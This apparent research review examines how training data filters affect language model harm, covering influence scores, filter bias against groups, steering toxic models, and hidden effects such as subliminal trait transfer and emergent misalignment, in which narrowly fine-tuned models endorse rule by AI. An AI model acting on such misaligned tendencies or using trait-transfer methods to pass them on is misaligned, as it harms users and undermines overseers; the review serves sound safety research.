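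The researchers' method measures the strength of a concept in the model's activations instead of the probability of an answer. They first find a direction v in the activations that represents a trait such as "evil", for example by comparing responses that do and do not show it. They then set f(θ) to v · a, where a is the list of activations at one layer. The method still uses the gradients and the inverse Hessian to estimate how each training example would affect f. With this change, the features of the training data that contributed most to the answer about revenge concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

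In that dataset, these features appeared almost entirely in harmful examples. A pretraining corpus would also contain ordinary histories of slavery and reports of crimes, and the experiment does not show whether the method could distinguish these from harmful text.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence by fine-tuning two models with seven to eight billion parameters on four datasets. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless, and the other half contained offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure computer code or mistakes in school mathematics. They removed the highest-ranked examples, fine-tuned the model again and had a language model rate its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. But the main comparisons did not include a moderation classifier, so they do not show whether the method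 works better than judging the examples directly.

The researchers also showed that the calculation can be simplified by replacing the Hessian and some of the other terms with identity matrices. This leaves a comparison between v and the difference between the activations for the training response and those for the model's own response to the same prompt, which is similar to the probing vector of Xiao and Aranguri. Leaving out the model's own response gives an even simpler score that needs no gradients, v · a for the training example. The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples. The times for the first two methods exclude calculating the inverse Hessian.

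| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Difference from the model's own response | 142 seconds |
| Activations of the training example only | 57 seconds |

The two fast methods did well when the harmful training examples resembled the behaviour in the test, as with offensive opinions. The simpler one sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, which do not look evil but still made the model's answers worse. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* proposes a compromise that uses activation gradients instead of parameter gradients, which it describes as noisy and compute-intensive.

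Kowal and colleagues also used real data from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning a model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the simplest method ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The improvement is useful, but the original problem was small. Part of the improvement may come from training on less data, because the "evil" score generally rose as the researchers added more.

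### Which bad advice matters most?

A classifier may distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones without showing which harmful examples do the most damage. Paulo and colleagues studied this with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad data starts to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice and asked it 44 questions on other subjects. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, rated the answers, and the rated answers also defined misaligned behaviour for the influence scores.

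The researchers then removed 20% of the examples and repeated the fine-tuning. They compared influence scores with WildGuard, a moderation classifier, using 12 training runs for each method. WildGuard classified all the examples as harmful, so the researchers ranked them by the probability it assigned to that label.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | little change |
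| 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores clearly contained information that WildGuard's ratings didn't. Removing the least influential examples made the model worse, probably because the remaining training data had a stronger effect on average. But a model trained without the most influential fifth still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, so the scores were more useful for understanding the data than for making it safe.

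WildGuard was at a disadvantage in this test because it was not designed to rank one piece of bad advice against another. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that a better measure of harmfulness may exist. They also tried a dataset in which half the advice was good. WildGuard distinguished good from bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence scores calculated with EK-FAC. This time, removing the examples WildGuard flagged as harmful also changed the model's behaviour, but the researchers report that influence scores still filtered the data better.

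The researchers could not explain why some advice was more influential. Overconfident or obviously wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but choosing examples by these qualities had less effect than choosing them by influence. The length of an example and the model's loss on it were also poor predictors of influence. Without an explanation, a developer would find it hard to check whether the filter is removing text for a good reason.

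The researchers calculated influence from answers to their test questions, which could have made the filter work unusually well on those questions. When they used only half the questions to calculate influence, they got similar results on the full test. The same model still judged the answers both for calculating influence and for the test. Its scores correlated at about 0.9 with those of another judge, GPT-4.1-mini, so the results probably do not depend much on which of the two judged the answers.

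### Why deletion can have little effect

Documents with high influence scores are not always good candidates for deletion. The formula estimates the effect of a very small change in a document's weight, near the model's final parameters. Removing many documents and retraining is a much larger change, and the effects of individual documents may not add up. If a hundred documents contain the same insult and ten are enough to learn it, the model will still learn it after fifty are removed. Paulo and colleagues found this kind of redundancy when fine-tuning on a random 5% of the bad advice made the model slightly more misaligned than fine-tuning on all of it.

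Luo, Wang and colleagues directly tested whether deleting fine-tuning examples or doubling their weight could change how often a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For four models with one to seven billion parameters, they selected the 2.5% of examples with the highest influence on this behaviour and the 2.5% with the lowest. They deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight, and trained each model again. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Neither method reliably worked better than doing the same to random examples.

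Rewriting the same examples worked much better than deleting them. The researchers kept each question but replaced its answer with one that encouraged or discouraged declining. This changed the models' behaviour in the intended direction, usually by much more than rewriting random examples did. They found a similar pattern for refusals of unsafe requests. Influence scores may therefore be more useful for finding examples to rewrite than examples to delete. This is consistent with Coalson and colleagues' finding that penalising tokens helped more than ignoring them, and with Maini and colleagues' results with rewritten pages.

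Paulo and colleagues did get an effect from deletion, but they removed 20% of the examples instead of 2.5%. Their dataset also contained only one kind of bad advice, whereas Luo, Wang and colleagues used general fine-tuning data. A pretraining corpus is even more varied and repetitive, so deletion may be less effective there.

### Computing cost and proxy models

Calculating a document's gradient takes about as much computation as training on it once. If the scoring model is as large as the one the developer wants to train, scoring the corpus takes at least as much computation as a full pass of training. This is far more than O'Brien and colleagues' filter used.

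Coalson and colleagues needed 145 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor to score a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B. They cut this to 7.5 hours by processing documents in batches, using less precise arithmetic and switching to the smaller Pythia-160M. At that rate, the 9.7 trillion tokens left after Reflection's quality filtering would take about 73,000 processor hours, or three days on 1,000 processors. The benchmark *DATE-LM (2025)* reports that another approximation, DataInf, is much faster than EK-FAC.

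Three days is feasible for a large developer, but only if a model with 160 million parameters can find the documents that matter for training a far larger one. Coalson and colleagues found that small proxy models worked well in their experiments. They used each of several models to select tokens and trained the others on the resulting data. Maximum toxicity never differed by more than 0.044 from its level when a model was trained on data selected using its own scores. The smallest proxy often did about as well as the largest. But the largest model they trained from scratch had only about eight times as many parameters as the smallest proxy, and they consider the method currently impractical for commercial models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

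Paulo and colleagues found that scores transferred less well between models. Influence scores from two runs of the same model with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. When they filtered OLMo 3's data with another model's scores, the filter usually still worked, but less well than with OLMo 3's own scores. Scores from models in the same family did not clearly agree more than scores from models in different families.

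The two studies may disagree because toxic language is easier to identify than the most damaging bad advice. Any language model can learn that a slur makes abuse more likely, but the effect of a poor career tip may depend on what the model has already learned. Another possible reason is that Coalson and colleagues trained their models from scratch on the same text, while Paulo and colleagues compared models that different developers had trained on different data. A small proxy may therefore be enough for harm with a distinctive vocabulary, but there is less reason to trust it for subtler effects.

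## Direct comparisons of filters and what they remove by mistake

Most researchers test one filter on their own data, which makes their error rates hard to compare. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier instead ran seven filters on the same web pages. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets, and found eight ways of keeping out harmful text:

- using only respected sources, such as Wikipedia and books
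- collecting pages that people have recommended, such as links with at least three upvotes on Reddit
- keeping pages that resemble high-quality text
- toxicity classifiers
- word lists and similar rules
- lists of blocked websites
- asking people to help choose or check the data
- following an internal safety policy, usually with few details

The first three select text for its reputation or quality, so they need no definition of harm. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, the survey found no mention of filtering for harm. The developers may still have done some, since Anthropic has published its own filtering experiments. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent reports generally disclose less about filtering than those from a few years earlier, and few developers release the code or the removed text.

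### Seven filters on the same pages

The seven filters were two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters. The word lists were Shutterstock's, which Google used for C4, and a shortened version of Hatebase, a collection of hate speech terms. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 crawl. They used software to find people's names and matched these to Wikidata, a public database, to learn each person's gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category includes people from former colonies and some ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

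The table shows what share of each group's mentions the filters removed.

| Filter | Western women | Post-colonial women | Western men | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.52% | 0.21% | 0.22% |
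| Quality (like Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.2% |
| Quality (like OpenWebText) | 33.1% | 33.4% | 44.6% | 42.6% |

The filters for harm usually removed women more often than men. Stranisci and Hardmeier write that they always did, but their figures show two exceptions. Perspective removed post-colonial women at the same rate as men, and Hatebase removed post-colonial men slightly more often than Western women.

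The effect on the whole corpus was small. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and 21.2% (calculated from the table) after filtering with the Shutterstock list. Some of the difference may also be intentional. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common in the unfiltered text. The study measured how often filters removed mentions of each group, but not how many of those removals were mistakes.

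The two word lists also picked out different material. The Shutterstock list mostly matched words such as "porn" and "nude", while Hatebase matched "slave" and "blacks". One of Hatebase's five most frequent matches was "married to", which probably flagged many ordinary biographies.

The profanity-check classifier flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, and FastText flagged 77% of them, but profanity-check and FastText often disagreed with each other.

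Both quality filters kept most of the sentences flagged as harmful. The Wikipedia filter kept 93.5% of them according to one passage in the paper and 90.5% according to a table.

### What the C4 word list removed

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined 100,000 random documents that the Shutterstock list had excluded from C4. They grouped the documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary, and only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics.

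If the list's purpose was to remove sexual content, its precision was therefore roughly 31%. This is an estimate, because a mostly sexual cluster can include a sex education page and a political cluster can include hate speech. The clusters show which subjects the list removed, but not how many of the removed documents were harmless.

The researchers also searched for 22 kinds of identity terms and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. They used pointwise mutual information:

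PMI = log[p(mention and removal) / (p(mention) × p(removal))].

If a filter removes 20% of all documents but 40% of those that mention a group, the ratio of the two rates is 2 and the PMI is positive. If the rates are equal, the PMI is 0. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest association with removal, above racial and ethnic terms. One likely reason is that pages about sexual orientation often contain "sex" or other words on the filter's list, even when they aren't pornographic.

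According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), Xu and colleagues (2021) found that methods for reducing toxicity, including data filters, can make a model worse at predicting text from underrepresented communities. The decline was greatest when a toxicity classifier controlled the model's output. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter likewise harmed predictions of African American English more than those of White Aligned English.

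### Do definition-free features avoid this bias?

A filter can treat groups unequally even if its designers weren't thinking about harm or those groups. Suppose 40% of harmless posts in one dialect are shorter than 50 words, compared with 10% in another. A minimum length of 50 words would then remove harmless posts in the first dialect four times as often.

The quality filters above need no definition of harm, but they removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. The OpenWebText filter raised women's share of mentions, calculated from the table, from 21.5% to 24.7%. This change was about ten times as large as the one from the Shutterstock list and in the opposite direction. Longpre and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which Gururangan and colleagues found that scores from the quality filter described for GPT-3 did not track factual accuracy or literary acclaim and tended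 to be higher for the kind of language used in wealthier areas. Perplexity filters have a similar problem with dialect.

Filtering without a definition of harm can also make bias harder to notice. Anyone who reads the Shutterstock list can see that it might exclude pages about sex education. A perplexity threshold doesn't show what it might exclude, so a developer has to measure how often it removes text by or about each group. The developer can do this without defining harm, as long as they can identify the groups. But they need a definition to tell whether the removals were mistakes, because one group's text may contain more of what they want to remove.

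Only random removal would treat all groups equally on average, but it would not lower the harmful share of the corpus. A feature that correlates with harm may also correlate with dialect, subject or age, whether or not it was chosen using a definition of harm.

### Models trained on differently filtered data

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters to measure how pretraining data affects a model's abilities. They started from C4 without its word list and from the Pile, a collection of 22 sources. Their toxicity filter used Perspective, and their quality filter was a classifier Google used for its PaLM and GLaM models. They also tried "inverse" filters, which removed the least toxic or the highest-quality text.

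The table shows C4 results as percentage changes from the unfiltered model. The researchers fine-tuned each model before testing it on question answering or recognising toxic text. A lower threshold means a stricter filter in both cases.

| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
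| Toxicity, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Shutterstock word list | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Quality, threshold 0.975 | 91% | +7.3% | −0.1% | +2.5% |
| Quality, threshold 0.7 | 46% | +9.6% | +1.8% | +0.7% |
| Highest-quality text removed | 73% | +9.7% | −0.9% | −3.1% |

Toxicity filtering made the models less toxic but worse at recognising toxicity. At the strictest threshold, most of the drop in accuracy was on two rounds of DynaHate, a test designed to be difficult for classifiers. Accuracy on the harder round fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, while accuracy on Toxigen, another test, fell by less than one percentage point. Fine-tuning on labelled examples of toxic text did not make up for the removed pretraining data.

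Smaller differences in recognition are less reliable, because Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for most settings and give two different scores, 91.2 and 93.1, for the unfiltered C4 model on the same recognition test. The effect of quality filtering is one of these smaller differences. One caption in the paper describes it as a loss, but the scores and the main text show a gain for all but the mildest filter.

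The researchers acknowledge that losing data probably explains part of the decline in question answering. It can't explain everything, because the mildest quality filter removed 9% of the data and improved the results. Training a model on a random 61% of C4 would have shown how much of the decline at the strictest toxicity threshold came from having less text.

The kinds of text involved help explain why quality filtering made the models more toxic. Books scored highly for quality but contained more profanity and sexual material than any other part of the Pile. In general, documents with high toxicity scores had better quality scores than those with low ones. This does not explain all the results, since removing the highest-quality text from C4 also increased toxicity.

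The researchers also removed one source at a time from the Pile, which lets readers compare filtering by source with filtering by toxicity score.

| Removed from the Pile | Data removed | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 7% | −6.2% | −1.3% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −5.2% | −1.5% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | +4.2% | −0.4% |
| Text above 0.7 on Perspective | 9% | −18.1% | −1.0% |

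Filtering with a toxicity classifier reduced toxic output about three times as much as filtering by source, in this case by removing all books. The classifier removed slightly more data but did no more harm to the model's ability to recognize toxicity. Part of its advantage may come from using Perspective both to filter the data and to score the results, but the difference is large. Removing books also lowered question-answering scores by 2.7%.

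### Attribution methods and safety classifiers

*DATE-LM* compares data attribution, which ranks training examples by their estimated effect on a model, with classifiers that judge whether text is unsafe. The researchers added 66 to 97 unsafe conversations from one of three collections to 10,000 harmless ones, so less than 1% of the fine-tuning data was unsafe. They gave the attribution methods another 10 to 30 unsafe examples to use as queries.

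The test had two settings. The homogeneous setting had only ordinary conversations and unsafe ones. The heterogeneous setting also included 66 to 121 conversations in which an assistant refused a harmful request. These refusals are harmless but share much of their vocabulary with the unsafe conversations.

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision as a filter removes more of the unsafe examples. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the fraction of examples that are unsafe, which here is less than 0.01. The table averages over the three collections and shows attribution results for Llama 3.2 1B. Times are in hours on an Nvidia A6000 GPU.

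| Method | Homogeneous | Heterogeneous | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 | – |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 0.269 | 0.253 | – |
| Representation similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 | – |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 2.5 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.686 | 0.510 | 1.25 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 12 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 | 10 |

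Representation similarity compares each example's final-layer activations with those of the queries, so it doesn't estimate the effect of training. LESS compares gradients after correcting for how the training algorithm scales them. Neither method needs an inverse Hessian, but both found unsafe text more accurately than EK-FAC and DataInf, which approximate one.

Adding refusals hardly affected the classifiers but lowered every attribution score considerably. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, representation similarity fell from 0.989 to 0.585. A refusal and a harmful answer may discuss the same crime in similar words, and the attribution methods ranked many refusals among the most suspicious examples. Removing these refusals might delete some of the text that teaches a model to refuse.

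The choice of queries mattered even more. When the researchers replaced their usual queries, which were answers from the unsafe collections, with a model's own unsafe answers, LESS's score on one collection fell from 0.724 to 0.006, no better than chance. The attribution methods therefore relied on carefully chosen unsafe examples as well as on the training data.

Good detection did not guarantee a safer model. In the homogeneous setting, the researchers removed the 30 examples that each method ranked highest, fine-tuned the models again, and used GPT-4o to judge the models' answers to harmful requests. The table shows the rate of fully harmful answers, averaged over three models and three collections.

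| Training data | Fully harmful answers |
|---|---|
| All examples | 49.6% |
| Without WildGuard's top 30 | 48.9% |
| Without representation similarity's top 30 | 47.1% |
| Without LESS's top 30 | 40.7% |
| Harmless examples only | 40.1% |

Removing the examples selected by LESS worked almost as well as leaving out every unsafe example, while removing those selected by WildGuard made little difference. This agrees with Paulo and colleagues' finding for bad advice that the examples that look most harmful don't always have the greatest effect.

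However, some of the individual results look like noise. For one collection, removing the examples that representation similarity ranked highest raised the 8B model's rate of harmful answers from 60% to 74%. The researchers generated the answers five times but do not report repeating the training. They also did not test removing 30 random examples.

The test may also have favoured LESS. For one collection, every reported rate is a multiple of 2%, as expected from five answers to each of ten prompts. The query set for that collection also contained ten prompts, and if they were the same ten, LESS had selected training data using the test questions. The researchers did not repeat the retraining test with refusals in the data, which would probably have worsened LESS's results.

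Gradient methods were also slow. LESS took nine hours to score about 10,000 conversations with the 8B model, and EK-FAC and DataInf needed too much compute to run at that size. *DATE-LM* also tests the selection of pretraining text, but it measures general ability, not harm. In that test, a simple classifier for educational text did about as well as attribution methods or better, with a fraction of the compute needed to compare gradients.

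### When removing toxic text makes a model harder to control

Longpre and colleagues suggest leaving toxic text in pretraining data because developers can reduce toxic output later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such text makes the later correction more effective. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. They varied the posts' share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each step.

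Their explanation concerns how a model represents concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than dimensions to represent them in, so the directions for different concepts overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where v is the direction of a concept in the activations, scaled to length 1. If the directions for toxicity and anger have a dot product of 0.8, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units away from anger. If the dot product is 0.1, the side effect is much smaller.

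In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. In the larger models, they trained simple classifiers on the activations to detect toxicity, which does not measure entanglement directly. The classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate for the model with 25% 4chan data, and they reached high accuracy on more parts of that model.

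They then tried to reduce toxicity by steering, which shifts a model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan posts. Perspective scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Loss measures prediction errors on ordinary text.

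| Steering | Toxigen, C4 only | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RTP, C4 only | RTP, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the C4 model without steering, but less toxic when both were steered at the same strength. Steering also raised the 4chan model's loss more, so it is fairer to compare results with a similar loss. The 4chan model with medium steering had a loss of 2.85, and the C4 model with strong steering had a loss of 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, the 4chan model was less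 toxic on both benchmarks than the C4 model with medium steering, and its loss was lower.

The strongest steering gave the best toxicity scores, but it also made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The steered model's loss of 3.23 corresponds to a perplexity of about 25, nearly twice the 13.5 of the C4 model without steering.

The benefit of adding 4chan data varied across other ways of reducing toxicity. With preference training, adding 10% 4chan data lowered the toxicity score from 38.9 to 27.5 on Toxigen and from 29.7 to 13.0 on RTP. With ordinary fine-tuning, the improvements were only about two points. The benefit generally stopped growing at 10% or 15% 4chan data and had started to shrink by 20%.

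Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded 46% of the time against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. They used only 200 prompts for each, so the difference could be due to chance. Without steering, success rates were 80% and 82%.

The models with 4chan data had also trained on more text in total and on more informal conversation, so toxicity itself may not have been responsible for the results. Training another model with the same number of inoffensive forum posts instead would have tested this. Still, the results agree with those of Maini and colleagues, who found that a model trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests after further fine-tuning.

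### Toxic language and dangerous technical knowledge

The argument for keeping toxic text depends on the premise that a model must recognise toxicity to avoid it. This is plausible for rudeness, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model can learn about rudeness from ordinary text anyway.

Instructions for making a biological weapon differ from toxic text because the knowledge itself is dangerous. A model can recognise that a request concerns a dangerous virus without knowing how to make the virus more infectious. Training it on the technical details might help it identify a disguised request, but would also give it more to reveal if someone bypassed its safeguards. Li and colleagues tested only toxicity and suggest studying other kinds of unwanted data, so their results are not evidence against removing weapons knowledge.

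The difference matters most for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the 4chan model can turn off the steering, which leaves a model more toxic than if its developer had never added the posts. A developer might accept this for rude language, but the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were useful because they had no hidden weapons knowledge for an attacker to recover.

Even for toxicity, a developer can filter out the text and use a separate classifier, trained on unfiltered data, to check what the filtered model writes. The classifier would recognise abuse without the main model having to learn from it. This would not protect an open-weight model, because users can switch the classifier off.

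### Which results can be compared

The table lists the main comparisons. Results within each row are comparable, but most results in different rows are not.

| Study | Filters | Data | Model size | Measure of harm | Main result | Comparable with other rows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranisci and Hardmeier | Word lists, toxicity classifiers, quality filters | Common Crawl, 2024 | No model trained | Flags from the word lists and classifiers | Quality filters kept 69% to over 90% of flagged sentences | No: measures sentences, not model behaviour |
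| Dodge and colleagues | Shutterstock word list | Pages excluded from C4 | No model trained | Subject of each cluster | 31% of removed pages were in largely sexual clusters | No: examines only removed pages |
| Longpre and colleagues | Toxicity, quality, source, word list | C4 and the Pile | 1.5 billion | Toxic output, scored by Perspective | Strictest toxicity filter cut toxic output by 52% and recognition by 5% | Direction only, with Li and colleagues |
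| *DATE-LM* | Attribution methods, safety classifiers | Fine-tuning conversations | 1 to 8 billion | Labelled unsafe examples; answers judged by GPT-4o | Classifiers were more robust to refusals; LESS did best in retraining | No: different stage of training |
| Li and colleagues | None; added 4chan posts | C4 and 4chan | 1 billion | Toxicity scored by Perspective | 10% 4chan data made steering more effective | Direction only, with Longpre and colleagues |

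Longpre et al. and Li et al. both found that models trained on more toxic text produce more of it and recognise it better. The sizes of these effects can't be compared, because one study removed text from a corpus and the other added posts from a single forum. Both studies used Perspective, which its owner can change without notice. Longpre et al. cite evidence that this makes older scores hard to reproduce.

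Even results for the same filter can differ greatly. The Shutterstock list removed 21% of the data when Longpre and colleagues applied it to C4, but no more than 4.2% of any group's mentions in Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests. In C4, one listed word removes a whole page, while Stranisci and Hardmeier flagged only the sentence that contained it.

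## Harmful training effects that the text does not show

Some training data makes a model worse even though a careful reader would find nothing harmful in it. A model can acquire another model's bad tendencies from lists of numbers, or piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless facts. A filter could remove every document that its labellers considered harmful and still keep all of this data.

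### Traits passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. The model with the trait is the teacher, and the model that learns from its output is the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals:

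1. Instruct the teacher to love an animal, such as wolves.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune the student on these sequences, without the instruction about wolves.
5. Ask the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each, and count how often it mentions wolves.

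For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best of several training settings. But the effect was fragile. Training and testing had both included a standard instruction stating the model's name, and when the researchers left it out of the test, the same trained model mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. A preference for dolphins did not transfer, and Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning.

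Harmful traits can transfer in the same way as a fondness for wolves. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, cite earlier results in which student models became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher. In their own experiments, the student wrote all the text and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token. Misalignment still transferred, and more strongly than with ordinary fine-tuning. Filtering the teacher's text cannot prevent this, because the training uses no text from the teacher.

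### Does the student need the same base model?

The original explanation assumes that the teacher and student start with the same parameters. Suppose a base model has two parameters, a and b, both 0. Its answer to a number prompt is a + b, and the strength of its preference for wolves is b. Fine-tuning the teacher to prefer wolves changes its parameters to (1, 2), so it now answers 3. The student starts at (0, 0) and is trained to give the same answer. Both parameters affect the answer equally, so training raises each to 1.5. The student's preference for wolves has therefore risen from 0 to 1.5, although it was trained only on numbers.

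Cloud, Le and colleagues proved more generally that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. The proof does not cover a student whose starting parameters differ from the teacher's, since the parameters that affect the numbers it outputs may have nothing to do with wolves. The original experiments found no transfer between models with different starting parameters.

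In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this more thoroughly with two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They trained thousands of students on numbers from biased teachers, and control students on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical increase among those students.

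| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared base model, but it is much stronger with one. The largest effects between different Pythia models often required training the student for so long that it also became worse at predicting ordinary text.

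The two studies differ on the role of LoRA, which trains only added parameters. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters, and concluded that LoRA causes it. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they fully trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The difference may come from the models or the training settings.

Neither study put such data into a pretraining corpus. Tang and colleagues came closest by fine-tuning versions of Pythia saved at different points in pretraining. Transfer through numbers was weak in the early versions and increased sharply in later ones. Later versions were generally better at both passing on and acquiring a preference, though the two abilities did not always develop together.

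These results suggest that subliminal learning is unlikely to happen through ordinary web pages, because they come from many people and unrelated models. The risk is probably greater when a developer uses one of its own models to write or rewrite pretraining text for a closely related model.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, is a harmful effect of training that extends far beyond the subject of the training data. Askin and colleagues describe the best-known case, in which a model fine-tuned only on insecure code may endorse rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny. A programmer could find the flaws in the code, but it contains nothing that a filter for hate speech or weapons knowledge is designed to remove.

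Askin and colleagues studied what determines how far misalignment spreads, using twelve combinations of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad answers from one combination and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment usually spread more easily to another subject than to another task. For instance, a model trained on bad medical tutoring was likely to be a bad finance tutor too. Removing bad medical text would therefore not protect a model's medical answers if similar text about finance remained.

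Developers may not be able to prevent this spread by adjusting the training process. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a regular relationship between how strongly a model learns a narrow behaviour and how far that behaviour spreads. When the researchers fine-tuned all of a model's parameters, changing the usual training settings generally reduced the spread only if the model also learned the behaviour less strongly.

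There is less evidence for pretraining. Askin and colleagues pretrained a small model on an artificial language in which every task had two possible answers, one of which they called misaligned. For a difficult task, including more misaligned answers in pretraining made misalignment spread further after fine-tuning. But neither answer was harmful, so the experiment shows how a behaviour can spread, not whether harmful text would have the same effect.

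Tice and colleagues used realistic text and a much larger model, but their added documents openly described misaligned AI. They tested whether the effect survived later training in following instructions and answering safely. After this training, the model trained with the added documents chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on bad behaviour may make it easier to correct, as Li and colleagues found with toxic posts. But some other ways of adding the documents caused a lasting increase in misalignment.

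Neither experiment shows whether a little insecure code in a pretraining corpus would make a large model misaligned, since the rest of the corpus might counteract its effect. In the fine-tuning experiments by Askin and colleagues, further training on good answers from almost any one combination of subject and task nearly eliminated misalignment. But those good answers came after the bad ones, whereas a pretraining corpus usually mixes the two.

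### Knowledge that no single document contains

Harmless facts can also be dangerous when combined. Suppose one document says that a certain solvent destroys a type of rubber seal. A second lists the pumps that use this seal, and a third says that a chemical plant's emergency cooling depends on one of those pumps. Someone reviewing each document separately would have no reason to label it harmful, but together they show how to disable the cooling system.

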